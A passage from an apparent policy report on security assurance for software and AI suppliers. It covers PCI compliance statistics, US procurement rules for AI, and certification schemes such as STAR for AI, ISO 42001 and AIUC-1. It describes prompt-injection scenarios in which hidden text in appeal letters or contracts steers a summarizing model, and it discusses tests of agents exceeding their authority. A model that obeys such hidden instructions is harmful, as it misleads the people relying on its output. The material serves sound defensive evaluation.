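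The recent jump may come largely from a change in what Veracode counted. According to a footnote, all three figures come from static scans, which examine code without running it. But elsewhere the report gives a failure rate of 47.7 percent for static scans combined with tests of running software and checks of third-party libraries, which leaves exactly 52.3 percent of applications passing. A chart limited to static scans appears to show a 68.6 percent failure rate in 2024, which would mean a pass rate of about 31 percent, roughly the same as in the tenth volume.

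The sample also grew from 1,591 applications to 457,000. OWASP revised the list several times, so passing in 2024 meant meeting a different standard than in 2009. In Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which covers 1.6 million applications, the failure rate rose from 48 to 50 percent. Veracode gives regulation some of the credit for the earlier improvement, but it does not compare applications that handle card data with those that don't, so its figures can't isolate any effect of PCI DSS.

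Insecure code is probably not caused by ignorance of the Top 10. Language models have almost certainly seen the list many times in training, yet Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) found that code written by more than 100 models passed only 56 percent of its security tests on average.

Verizon, which sells PCI DSS assessments, measures whether companies keep their controls in place between yearly audits. It uses draft reports from interim assessments of companies, nearly all of which had passed a previous audit. The share with every required control in place was 55.4 percent in 2016, 27.9 percent in 2019 and 14.3 percent in 2023. The share had been rising before 2016. According to Digital Transactions, the interim failure rate fell from 88.9 percent in Verizon's 2014 report to 80 percent in its 2015 report.

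The 2023 figure comes from a small sample. Verizon's percentages fit 9 fully compliant companies out of 63 in 2023 and 11 out of 34 in 2022. By contrast, Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reported in 2018 that Verizon was adding about 400 assessment reports a year. Verizon also thinks preparing for version 4.0 distracted companies in 2023.

Full compliance is a strict measure, because version 3.2.1 had 417 test procedures and a company fails if it is missing a single control. The share of fully compliant companies roughly halved between 2019 and 2023, but the average share of controls not in place fell from 7.7 percent to 4.5 percent, so the typical company may have been missing fewer controls.

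In 2023, 84.6 percent of companies met requirement 6.5, which grew out of the Top 10. Only 75.4 percent met the requirement to protect software against known vulnerabilities, mainly by installing patches. Veracode found that half of applications fail a Top 10 test, but it looked at different companies, so its figure is not directly comparable with the rate for requirement 6.5. A company could easily meet that requirement and still have applications that fail the test, because assessors looked largely at procedures and training, while a scanner checks code.

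### Breached companies and compliance after the fact

Security Magazine's *Is Payment Card Security Slipping?* (2018) states that compliance "has been shown to help protect payment systems" from breaches. Defenders of PCI DSS often support this view by saying that no company was fully compliant when it was breached, but even if true, this is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose that investigators examine ten breached companies and find all ten noncompliant. Suppose also that compliance makes no difference to the risk of a breach. If 85.7 percent of all companies are noncompliant at any given time, as in Verizon's 2023 sample, the chance of this result is

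0.857¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. With the 2016 failure rate of 44.6 percent, the chance would be only about 0.0003, and ten out of ten would look like strong evidence that compliance protects.

That second calculation wrongly assumes that investigators judge breached companies by the same test as everyone else. An ordinary assessor checks a sample of systems without knowing where an attacker might get in. Digital Transactions quotes Verizon's statement that passing proves only compliance "at that moment, for the selected sample of sites, devices, and systems checked". An investigator arrives after the theft, knows which system the attacker used and can look for a missing control there. With hundreds of procedures to check, the investigator will usually find a missing control, but the same search might also find one at a company that had not been breached.

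According to Out-Law News, the supermarket chain Hannaford Bros. passed its PCI audit and then lost 4.2 million card numbers to attackers. A defender of the argument can dismiss this counterexample by saying that Hannaford must have fallen out of compliance after the audit, or that the assessor missed something. Either may be right, but in both cases the passed audit gave Hannaford's customers little assurance.

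A fairer test would record each company's compliance before any breach, follow the companies for several years, and compare breach rates between compliant and noncompliant companies of similar size and security budget. It would have to use that recorded status even if an investigator later disagreed with it.

### The steps taken by OWASP's AI lists

Others are starting to adopt OWASP's AI guidance in the same way. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines already cite the LLM list, and makers of AI testing tools sort their results by its categories. If the AI Exchange shaped the draft standard for the EU AI Act, as OWASP claims, that guide could gain more legal weight than the web Top 10 has had.

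The use of these results in formal assessments is much less developed. An auditor in the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme could accept scan results sorted by OWASP category as evidence for a control on hostile input, much as PCI assessors could accept a web scan. However, no rule comparable to PCI requirement 6.6 specifies when such a scan is enough.

No industry appears to have made an OWASP AI list a condition of doing business, as the card companies did with the web list in 2004. PCI DSS may come closest to covering the risks on those AI lists. Requirement 6.2.4 ends its description of injection attacks with the open-ended phrase "injection-type flaws", so an assessor could ask a shop whether a customer can trick its chatbot into revealing card data. But the requirement doesn't mention prompt injection or any OWASP list for AI, and another assessor could reasonably read it as covering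 only conventional code.

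## AI security requirements in government purchasing

Governments can write security requirements into their contracts, as the card companies did, and suppliers must accept them to make the sale. In the United States, a company selling AI to the government currently has to meet mostly general rules for federal information systems. The rules written specifically for AI either have not taken effect or apply to the purchasing agency, which passes some of them on to the supplier.

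### The memorandum on buying AI

The central rule is memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management, addressed it to the heads of federal agencies, so it binds agencies directly and suppliers only through contracts. It applies to solicitations issued since the end of September 2025 and to renewals of older contracts. It exempts the intelligence agencies, AI that forms part of a national security system, and common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as word processors.

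M-25-22 names no AI security framework, not even NIST's AI RMF, but it does require agencies to test the systems on offer before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable". Their contracts must also let them keep evaluating the system afterwards. For independent evaluations, agencies must use their own data, which the supplier should not be able to see. An agency may let the supplier run the tests, but it must then ask for results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce, if practicable.

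The stated purpose of these evaluations is to check that a system is fit for its job. The contract must also let the agency evaluate risks, so the agency could include simulated attacks, but OMB does not tell it to.

The main security requirement predates the memorandum. An agency may not deploy an AI system, including one that a contractor runs on its behalf, without an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision to accept the system's security risks. Other consequences depend on the contract. OMB encourages agencies to require suppliers to correct unacceptable system behavior and to return to an earlier version if a new one performs badly.

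### FedRAMP's route for AI services

Most suppliers offer AI as a cloud service, so federal purchases of AI often involve the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The program vets cloud services so that each agency does not have to repeat the full assessment. According to FedRAMP (2025), a statute and an OMB memorandum let it set the processes that agencies must follow when they assess, authorize and monitor these services. A supplier has no legal duty to apply, but few agencies will be able to use its service if it doesn't.

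The traditional FedRAMP route uses SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. According to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026), providers often spent years preparing documents, finding an agency to sponsor them and waiting for a review. A newer route, FedRAMP 20x, does not require a sponsor and replaces much of the written description with Key Security Indicators, short statements of what a secure service should achieve. In the first pilot, FedRAMP (2025) asked providers to automate checks of these indicators and have an outside assessor validate their approach.

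Since August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) has given priority for authorization to conversational AI services designed for routine use by federal workers. The General Services Administration (GSA, 2025), which houses FedRAMP and negotiates contracts that other agencies buy from, added that a service must be in demand, be on GSA's main contract schedule and be able to meet the 20x pilot requirements within two months. Demand means interest from at least five large agencies or an endorsement from the council of federal chief information officers. Coalfire's *Your Express Lane to FedRAMP Authorization for AI Services* lists further conditions, including single sign-on and a rule that models trained on one agency's data stay isolated unless the agency agrees otherwise.

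FedRAMP reviews services on the priority route sooner, but the route adds few requirements that address attacks on the model. The Key Security Indicators cover general cloud security, such as access management, logging and recovery from failures, so a chatbot could meet all of them and still follow instructions hidden in a document.

A second pilot, for services whose failure could cause serious but not catastrophic harm, ran from November 2025 to March 2026. It was open to prioritized AI services, graduates of the first pilot and a few other kinds of tool. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions and granted the first authorizations on March 6 (FedRAMP, 2026).

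### The proposed GSA clause

GSA has also drafted a contract clause for AI. The latest published version, from June 2026, is a nonbinding proposal. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, call it a proposed rule, while BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* describes it as an advance notice that comes before formal rulemaking, which would put it at an earlier stage.

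GSA released the first draft of its AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. Contracting officers would have had to include the clause in every GSA contract for AI capabilities. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) noted that it would have overridden suppliers' own license terms. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reported that GSA then extended the comment period and postponed the clause.

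The June version narrows the clause to large language models that process government data, but its duties extend to every company in the model's supply chain, including developers that never signed a government contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes several concessions to suppliers. For instance, suppliers could keep trade secrets out of the required documentation, and the government would have to give written notice and a chance to fix a breach before terminating a contract for cause.

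### The Pentagon's unfinished framework

Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys. The framework must cover insider threats, corrupted training data, tampering and theft, including theft of model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. The Secretary must then change the defense purchasing rules, "or take other similar action", so that companies that develop, deploy, store or host this AI follow the framework.

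Unlike M-25-22, section 1513 names existing frameworks. To the maximum extent feasible, the Pentagon must draw on NIST's SP 800 series, which includes SP 800-53, and extend its own schemes, such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). For now, the section binds only the Pentagon. It sets no deadline for the framework, but it does set one for a status update to Congress, which is due by June 16, 2026, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) in *The NDAA*. They also doubt that security will get much weight. The Secretary must balance it against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, and the current Secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared that "speed wins" in a January strategy memo.

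Congress has told the Pentagon to build its AI framework on CMMC, a program the Pentagon is still repairing. CMMC checks whether defense contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon had planned to start the program's second phase, with certification by outside assessors, on November 10, 2026. In July it suspended that phase and kept only the self-assessments, as Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*. In October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps for the program.

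The neighboring section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own AI security. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) lists August 31, 2026 as the deadline for a report to Congress. The report must cover gaps in current practice and alignment with industry frameworks, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

Congress had not finished the 2027 defense act by early December 2026, so it had not changed section 1513 of the 2026 act. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill passed by the full House with one that had cleared only a Senate committee. An early House subcommittee text, published in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House Armed Services Committee), would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying models quickly.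 None of its listed provisions amends section 1513 of the 2026 act, and its own section 1513 deals with autonomous weapons. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a separate Senate bill that would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

| Instrument | Security framework | Force on a supplier | Proof | Result of failure |
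|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | None specific to AI | Indirect, through contract terms | Agency evaluations and an authorization to operate | No deployment, plus any remedies in the contract |
| FedRAMP | SP 800-53, or Key Security Indicators under 20x | Indirect, because agencies must follow its process | Outside assessment, partly automated under 20x | No authorization |
| GSA clause, June 2026 version | Its own data-safeguarding rules | None while it is a proposal | Documentation, except trade secrets | Notice, a chance to fix the breach, then possible termination |
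| Section 1513 | NIST SP 800 series and CMMC | None until the Pentagon writes the framework and changes its purchasing rules | Undecided | Undecided |

### How NIST's documents become compulsory

NIST cannot require private companies to follow SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, but federal agencies can require their contractors to do so. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information, including on systems that contractors run. FIPS 200, a NIST standard that is binding on agencies, requires them to use the controls in SP 800-53. The agency selects the controls that suit the system, an assessor checks them, and an official decides whether to authorize the system. If a contractor runs the system, the agency writes the controls into the contract, and the contractor must meet them to keep the business.

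A standard clause in Pentagon contracts cites SP 800-171, a shorter NIST list of security requirements for contractors' own networks, and the Pentagon uses its CMMC program to check compliance. Like the card industry with the OWASP Top 10, the Pentagon cites an old edition. NIST issued a third revision in 2024, but the Pentagon kept its contractors on the second so that their obligations would not change abruptly.

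Two NIST projects could bring AI into this system. One is a profile of the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's voluntary list of security outcomes for organizations of any kind. The preliminary draft, from December 2025, applies those outcomes to securing AI systems, using AI to defend against attacks, and resisting attackers who use AI. The other is a set of overlays for SP 800-53. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system by adding, removing or explaining controls. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

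Neither the overlays nor the profile would bind a supplier just because NIST published it. The overlays could more easily become requirements, since agencies already use SP 800-53 to authorize systems. An official could add an overlay to the controls for a new chatbot without waiting for a law or a new purchasing rule. Section 1513 also gives the Pentagon a reason to use the overlays. The profile is looser, so a contract requiring a supplier to "align" with it would be about as hard to enforce as one requiring alignment with the AI RMF.

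The overlays would fill a gap. SP 800-53 already has controls for checking input and limiting what a program may access. Both matter for a language model, but an assessor may not think to apply them to prompt injection.

### One supplier and one sale

Gistline, a hypothetical company of 40 people, sells a cloud service that summarizes long documents using a language model licensed from a much larger developer. A civilian agency wants to use the service on appeals against refused benefits so that its staff can get through the files faster.

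The agency first considers whether the use is "high-impact", as defined in OMB's companion memorandum, M-25-21. The category covers AI whose output is the main basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. If the staff decide appeals from the summary and rarely open the file, this use probably qualifies. Gistline must then supply enough information for the agency to complete an AI impact assessment. The contract also needs terms on privacy, ownership and switching suppliers, and must bar Gistline from using non-public agency data to train commercially available models without consent.

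Some government purchasing documents for AI do not concern security. An executive order from July 2025 requires language models bought by agencies to be truthful and ideologically neutral. OMB's guidance on the order, M-26-04, tells agencies to request items such as an acceptable-use policy and a model card (a summary of how a model was built and what it can do). *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes templates that the Pentagon issued in October for this purpose. According to the templates, companies closer to the original developer generally have more information. Gistline is one step removed from the original developer, so much of what it can provide depends on what that developer chooses to share.

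Next, the agency tests the service on old appeal files that Gistline has never seen. Gistline also needs FedRAMP authorization. It probably won't qualify for the AI priority route, because its product is not conversational and five large agencies are unlikely to have asked for it. It can apply through the ordinary 20x process, or run its service on a cloud platform that FedRAMP has already authorized and rely on that platform for some of the controls. An agency official still has to authorize the particular use.

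| What Gistline produces | Main reason | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and acceptable-use policy | M-26-04 | Much of the same information goes into the impact assessment |
| Information for the impact assessment | M-25-21, if the use is high-impact | Model card, test results and privacy terms |
| Test procedures and any results | M-25-22 | Impact assessment |
| Terms on data use and privacy | M-25-22 | FedRAMP's rule on isolating data, for prioritized services, and GSA's proposed clause |
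| Security plan, or evidence for the Key Security Indicators | FedRAMP | The agency's authorization to operate |
| Outside assessor's report | FedRAMP | The agency's authorization to operate |
| List of known weaknesses and dates for fixing them | Authorization to operate | FedRAMP's continuing monitoring |
| Terms on pricing and moving data to another supplier | M-25-22 | Little |

The security documents overlap the most because FedRAMP is designed to let agencies reuse an existing assessment. The overlap is more of a nuisance in the model documentation, where Gistline may have to describe the same training data and limitations in three formats for three offices. A sale to the Pentagon could also require a self-assessment against SP 800-171 and, eventually, compliance with any requirements that result from section 1513.

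Someone appealing a refusal could attach a letter containing an invisible instruction for the model to describe the medical evidence as conclusive. Gistline could complete every document in the table without finding out whether its service would follow the instruction. The agency would find out in its trial, but only if the evaluators had planted such instructions in some of the test files. Planting them in a hundred files would take a few days at most, far less work than the rest of the sale.

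### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The British government relies more on guidance. Its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary, and a procurement policy note offers buyers optional questions about how bidders use AI. The firmer security conditions are general ones, such as the Cyber Essentials certificate that some contracts require.

A community of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes model contractual clauses for AI, updated in 2025. The full version is for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for other AI systems. Public bodies can choose whether to include the clauses in a contract, but they are binding once both sides sign. The full version follows the AI Act closely, so it commits the supplier to risk management, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight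 and an appropriate level of cybersecurity.

The word "appropriate" leaves the parties to decide much of what is required. An American agency starts from a catalogue of hundreds of controls, most of them written before language models were common, while a European buyer has a duty that applies to AI but must work out which measures and tests would satisfy it. A city government without AI specialists may find this hard and end up accepting the supplier's suggestions.

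### Higher standards or higher barriers

ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that such requirements give vendors a market incentive to design security in from the start. They would also set minimum protections against threats such as model theft and poisoned training data. The argument is plausible, particularly for protections that individual customers cannot check. Lawfare notes that the standards will become requirements in all relevant procurement contracts, so a careful supplier would not lose a Pentagon contract to a cheaper, more careless one.

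Whether other customers benefit depends on how suppliers respond. If Gistline fixes its one product to win the federal sale, every law firm that uses it gets the improvement. But suppliers often run a separate edition for the government, with its own servers and staff, and the protections may stay there. GSA's proposed clause would reach further up the supply chain than most, though a developer could respond by refusing to let small resellers serve the government.

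That possibility is one reason to worry that these rules favor large suppliers. Another is that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If assessments and paperwork cost $500,000, they would consume a quarter of a $2 million contract but only half a percent of a $100 million one. FedRAMP had authorized fewer than 350 services in its first ten years, and more than 75 others that agencies had already authorized were waiting for its review (FedRAMP, 2025). The 20x route has made entry easier, and 26 providers joined its first pilot. The priority route for AI favors established companies, because a company that five large agencies already want is seldom a newcomer. In M-25-22, OMB tries to counter this by telling agencies to seek out new entrants where appropriate and to avoid depending on one vendor.

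Reducing the burden of assessment on contractors can also weaken the evidence that they meet security requirements. Singsit (2026), in *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, attributes the suspension of CMMC's second phase to concerns about small contractors. The suspension saves them the price of an outside assessment, but the Pentagon has to rely more on what they report about themselves. In 2021 one contractor, MORSECORP, gave itself a score of 104 for its compliance with SP 800-171, on a scale from −203 to 110. A consultant it hired later scored it at −142. The company did not correct its score for almost a year, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. A single case cannot show how common such scores are, but it shows that a self-assessment can differ widely from an outsider's and that the government can punish a false statement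 it did not check at the time.

Government purchasing rules favor documents over tests less than critics claim. M-25-22 requires agencies to test AI before they buy it, if practicable, and 20x replaces some written descriptions with automated checks of how a service is set up. But the M-25-22 tests measure whether the AI does its job, and the 20x checks measure whether the cloud around it is secure, so a supplier can pass both without anyone having tried to manipulate the model. Agencies can close that gap without a new NIST document, because under M-25-22 they can already put hostile files in their test data and make a maximum attack success rate a condition of the contract.

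## Vendor questionnaires and certificates for AI suppliers

A private company buying AI has no equivalent of M-25-22 to follow, so it decides for itself how closely to examine a supplier. It can send a questionnaire, ask for a certificate or a security test report, or write its requirements into the contract.

Suppose a law firm is considering Gistline, the hypothetical 40-person company whose service summarizes long documents. The firm wants to use it on contracts drafted by opposing parties, who could hide a sentence telling the model to leave the penalty clause out of the summary. The firm has no AI specialists, and it wants to know how likely that trick is to work before buying the service.

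### The AI Controls Matrix and its questionnaire

A questionnaire is the cheapest option, and the firm does not need to write its own. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) has a 320-item Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire for AI (AI-CAIQ), which suppliers fill in for STAR for AI. The CSA based it on its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), whose first release had 243 control objectives, four fewer than the current version. According to the CSA's *AICM and AI-CAIQ FAQ* (2025), suppliers can use the questionnaire to assess themselves and buyers can use it to evaluate suppliers.

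Much of the matrix comes from the CSA's older catalogue for cloud services. Bregkou explains that the only entirely new domain is Model Security, which has 13 controls. A few AI controls also sit in the older domains. Most of Gistline's answers will therefore cover matters such as passwords, backups and staff. These are important to a law firm, since a stolen password could expose every client's contracts, but they are unrelated to the hidden sentence.

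The CSA writes separate guidance for model providers, application providers, cloud providers, AI customers and companies that run services in between. Gistline is an application provider and can truthfully answer that its cloud host or model developer handles many of the controls. But if Gistline and the model developer each assume that the other filters hostile input, both can answer honestly even though neither filters it.

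The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) lets a supplier answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documents them and gives a plan and a target date for closing them. This is better than pushing suppliers to pretend they have no gaps, but a buyer who only counts the "yes" answers will miss them.

### The STAR for AI levels

Level 1 of STAR for AI is the self-assessment. In the older STAR program for cloud services, a Level 1 listing is free and the supplier must update it every year, according to Copla's *CSA STAR*.

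THE Journal's *Cloud Security Auditing Tool Uses AI to Validate Providers' Security Assessments* (2025) reported that self-assessments for the cloud program varied in quality and that buyers often had to interpret them. The CSA responded with Valid-AI-ted, an AI system that scores a supplier's written answers and suggests improvements. The CSA gave its member companies unlimited free submissions to the cloud version, so a member could rewrite a failing answer until it passed, without changing its product. The scoring probably spares buyers some vague or contradictory paperwork, but it can't detect a well-written false answer.

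When Level 2 launched in November 2025, a supplier needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score. An outside auditor had examined the supplier's management system, but no person had to audit its answers about the AI controls. In March the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) set out how auditors should extend an ISO audit to the matrix and score how well the company manages its controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, suppliers can now also qualify through ISO/IEC 27001 or through SOC 2, an audit report on a service company's controls that is common in the United States. Level 2 listings can therefore rest on different evidence, depending on their date and route.

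Few companies had reached Level 2 by mid-2026. BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* reports that Andesite was the third in the world to do so. If the law firm required Level 2, it would have almost no suppliers to choose from.

### ISO/IEC 42001 in practice

ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are easier to find. Anthropic and the customer-service companies Sierra and Zendesk are among the holders. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, these three were the first to post their certificates in the STAR registry.

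An accredited certification body carries out the ISO 42001 audit in two stages. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a review of the management system's documents and design, followed by an evaluation of how the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly follow-up. Auditors work from samples of records and interviews, so they see only part of what the company does.

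The certificate covers how Gistline manages AI, not the summarizer itself, so the company could replace its language model several times before the certificate expired. The yearly follow-up should show whether Gistline has a sound process for approving such changes, but not whether the newest model follows hidden instructions.

The supplier proposes the scope of its certificate and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has chosen and justifies the ones it has left out. A buyer should ask for both the scope and the statement, because a certificate could cover the supplier's internal use of AI but not the product it sells.

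The system's main strength is its separation of roles. An accreditation body supervises the certification body, which did not write the standard and must not act as a consultant to the companies it certifies.

### AIUC-1, tests and insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup, sells a certificate based on test attacks against the product itself. The company launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, and certification can lead to insurance against damage an agent causes.

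AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 filing with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes the current certification procedure. AIUC-accredited auditors assess the supplier's controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the auditors' material and issues the certificate. The July 2026 release of the standard has 51 requirements in force. One is a program of adversarial testing, which should take place at least quarterly and include prompt injection and simulated malicious tool calls.

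One example in AIUC's filing applies to the support chatbot that can issue refunds. To prevent unauthorized refunds, the supplier restricts which payment tools the agent may use, limits the size or number of transactions, and logs every call. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, a step with no fixed equivalent in the ISO audit. The report records what happened, what the supplier fixed, and whether the fix worked when retested.

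AIUC-1 certification takes most organizations four to eight weeks, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026). *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by Fin, which sells AI customer-service agents, gives a range of four to ten weeks. It also states that the certificate lasts 12 months and requires technical testing at least every three months to stay valid. Quarterly tests suit products whose underlying model may change several times a year.

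AIUC's independence is harder to defend. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The supplier also picks its auditor and decides which agent to certify. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, stresses that it acts only as an assessor. But Schellman also says that AIUC helps clients find and close their gaps before testing them, which is help an ISO certification body is not allowed to give.

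AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business, so they have every reason to be strict. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. An insurer that pays the claims has much more reason to refuse to certify a dangerous agent than a company that mostly earns commissions on someone else's policies.

AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist also cited car safety as a precedent, telling Fortune (2025), "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies." The comparison is too favorable to AIUC, because the best-known American crash tester, which insurers fund, usually buys its cars from dealers and publishes both good and bad results. AIUC tests a product that the maker has submitted and prepared, and a buyer may never hear of a failure.

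AIUC-1 is also narrow by design. Bregkou found that 104 of the 247 controls in the CSA's matrix have no counterpart in AIUC-1. AIUC deliberately leaves 97 of those, including controls on the security of buildings and staff, to general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. An AIUC-1 certificate would give the law firm some assurance about hidden instructions but little about whether Gistline's laptops are safe from theft.

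| Evidence | Who assesses | What they examine | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI Level 1 | The supplier | Its own controls, in 320 answers | Yearly update in the cloud program |
| Level 1 with Valid-AI-ted | An AI system | The written answers | At each submission |
| STAR for AI Level 2, since March 2026 | An outside auditor | Controls in the matrix, sampled by risk | Alongside the ISO or SOC 2 audit |
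| ISO/IEC 42001 | An accredited certification body | The management system, through records and interviews | Every three years, with yearly follow-up |
| AIUC-1 | An accredited auditor and AIUC | Controls and test attacks on a chosen agent | Yearly audit, quarterly tests |

### Three answers to one question

The law firm asks Gistline whether it tests its service for prompt injection.

Gistline might reply, "Yes, in line with industry best practice." The firm can conclude only that someone at Gistline was willing to write this. The testing could be a monthly exercise by specialists or one developer trying three attacks in an afternoon. The answer still has some legal value if the contract makes it binding, because the firm could then hold Gistline to it.

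A longer questionnaire answer is not necessarily better. Wolfia's *How do you prevent prompt injection attacks in your AI features* offers suppliers an "expert answer" to adapt. It covers separating instructions from user content, restricting what the AI can access and testing the defenses. The advice is sound, but two suppliers with very different products could submit nearly the same answer.

Gistline's answer is more useful if the company attaches its testing plan, a dated summary of the last exercise and a list of the resulting fixes, because the firm can then reasonably conclude that Gistline has a working process. An auditor would look for similar evidence. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), the auditor verifies for control AIS-05 that security tests cover prompt injection and that the company tracks the results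 and fixes what it finds. For AIS-09, the auditor confirms that red teams try manipulative language and attacks in several languages. These steps are clearly better than the CSA's implementation guidelines, which give old website attacks as examples. But neither list of audit steps includes a maximum attack success rate, so a company that finds and records many successful attacks could still satisfy much of either list.

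Control AIS-15 addresses the cause of the problem, which is the model's difficulty in distinguishing instructions from data. The auditor obtains a list of the supplier's AI features, sorts them by risk, picks a sample and inspects how each one separates the user's content from the system's instructions. Gistline could separate the two by placing every contract between special markers. The auditor can confirm that the markers are there, but a model may still follow an instruction that appears between them.

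The most informative answer is a test report. Imagine that an outside tester hid instructions in 200 contracts, ran them through the version of the service that the firm would use, and found that none of them altered the summary. Even this leaves some risk. If the true success rate of such attacks were 1.5 percent, the chance of seeing no successes in 200 attempts would be

0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the test can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1.5 percent. For a law firm whose opponent gets one try per contract, that is probably acceptable. A company whose chatbot reads e-mail from strangers is in a worse position. At the same 1.5 percent, an attacker who sends 100 independent attempts has a 78 percent chance of at least one success. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so they may do better than the tester's fixed set.

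The test result is no longer valid once the product changes. AIUC's filing lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, such as a new model version, new system instructions, new tools and wider permissions. If Gistline has no test report, the firm can use a free trial to run its own test, planting instructions in its old contracts to see whether the product follows them, much as the agency could with its appeal files.

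### Whether buyers' assessments are form-filling

In the SANS survey of security practitioners, 69 percent of organizations ran AI-specific assessments of third parties in 2026, up from 57 percent in 2025. Bromiley adds that 47 percent "of that same pool" trusted suppliers to manage their own AI risk without auditing them, up from 27 percent. Bromiley argues that organizations can do both only if the assessment is "a form-filling exercise rather than a substantive probe".

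The share of organizations that both assess suppliers and trust them without an audit depends on what "pool" means, and Bromiley does not print the wording of the two questions. If it means the organizations that run assessments, then 47 percent of 69 percent, or about 32 percent of the whole sample, did both. If it means all respondents, the share could be anywhere from 16 percent, the smallest possible overlap between 69 and 47 percent, to 47 percent. Under either reading, a substantial number of organizations do both.

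But these positions are compatible, so "only possible" is too strong. An audit usually means inspecting a supplier's records and systems, and a buyer can learn a lot without one. The law firm could plant instructions in its old contracts, study the results and then decide not to audit Gistline, which would put it in both groups. A bank with 300 suppliers might audit the ten most important and trust the rest after reading their test reports.

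Form-filling may still be the most common explanation. In the same survey, AI security assessments and penetration testing were the most common governance activity, but only 30 percent of practitioners reported them as part of their work. That figure only weakly supports Bromiley, since it describes the respondents' own work and isn't limited to suppliers. The rise from 27 to 47 percent is too large to be sampling error if the 2025 sample was of similar size. It could reflect complacency, or the number of AI suppliers may have outgrown the staff available to audit them. SANS could find out by asking respondents whether an assessment in the past year led their organization to reject a supplier or make it fix something.

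### Terms for after the sale

A customer can use a contract to set obligations for a supplier's future conduct, since questionnaires, certificates and test reports describe only what the supplier has already done. AIUC's filing mentions audit rights, notice of changes, and arrangements for continuity and exit among the evidence a financial institution might keep about a high-risk system. The law firm could require Gistline to give 30 days' notice before replacing its model, to repeat the injection test on the new version and to share the results. If the injections' success rate exceeded an agreed limit, the firm could end the contract without penalty.

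Bargaining power limits this approach. Gistline would probably accept such terms to win a large client, but neither it nor the law firm can dictate terms to the much larger company that develops the model. Gistline can promise to pass on notice of a change only if the developer notifies Gistline.

### What certificates offer a buyer

A recognized certificate sets a common minimum, so a buyer without specialists doesn't have to work out what to demand. It also saves time for both buyer and supplier. If 300 customers each sent Gistline their own 100 questions every year, and each answer took five minutes, the company would spend 2,500 hours answering, more than one employee's working year. A single public set of answers could free most of that time for product work, if customers accepted it in place of their own forms.

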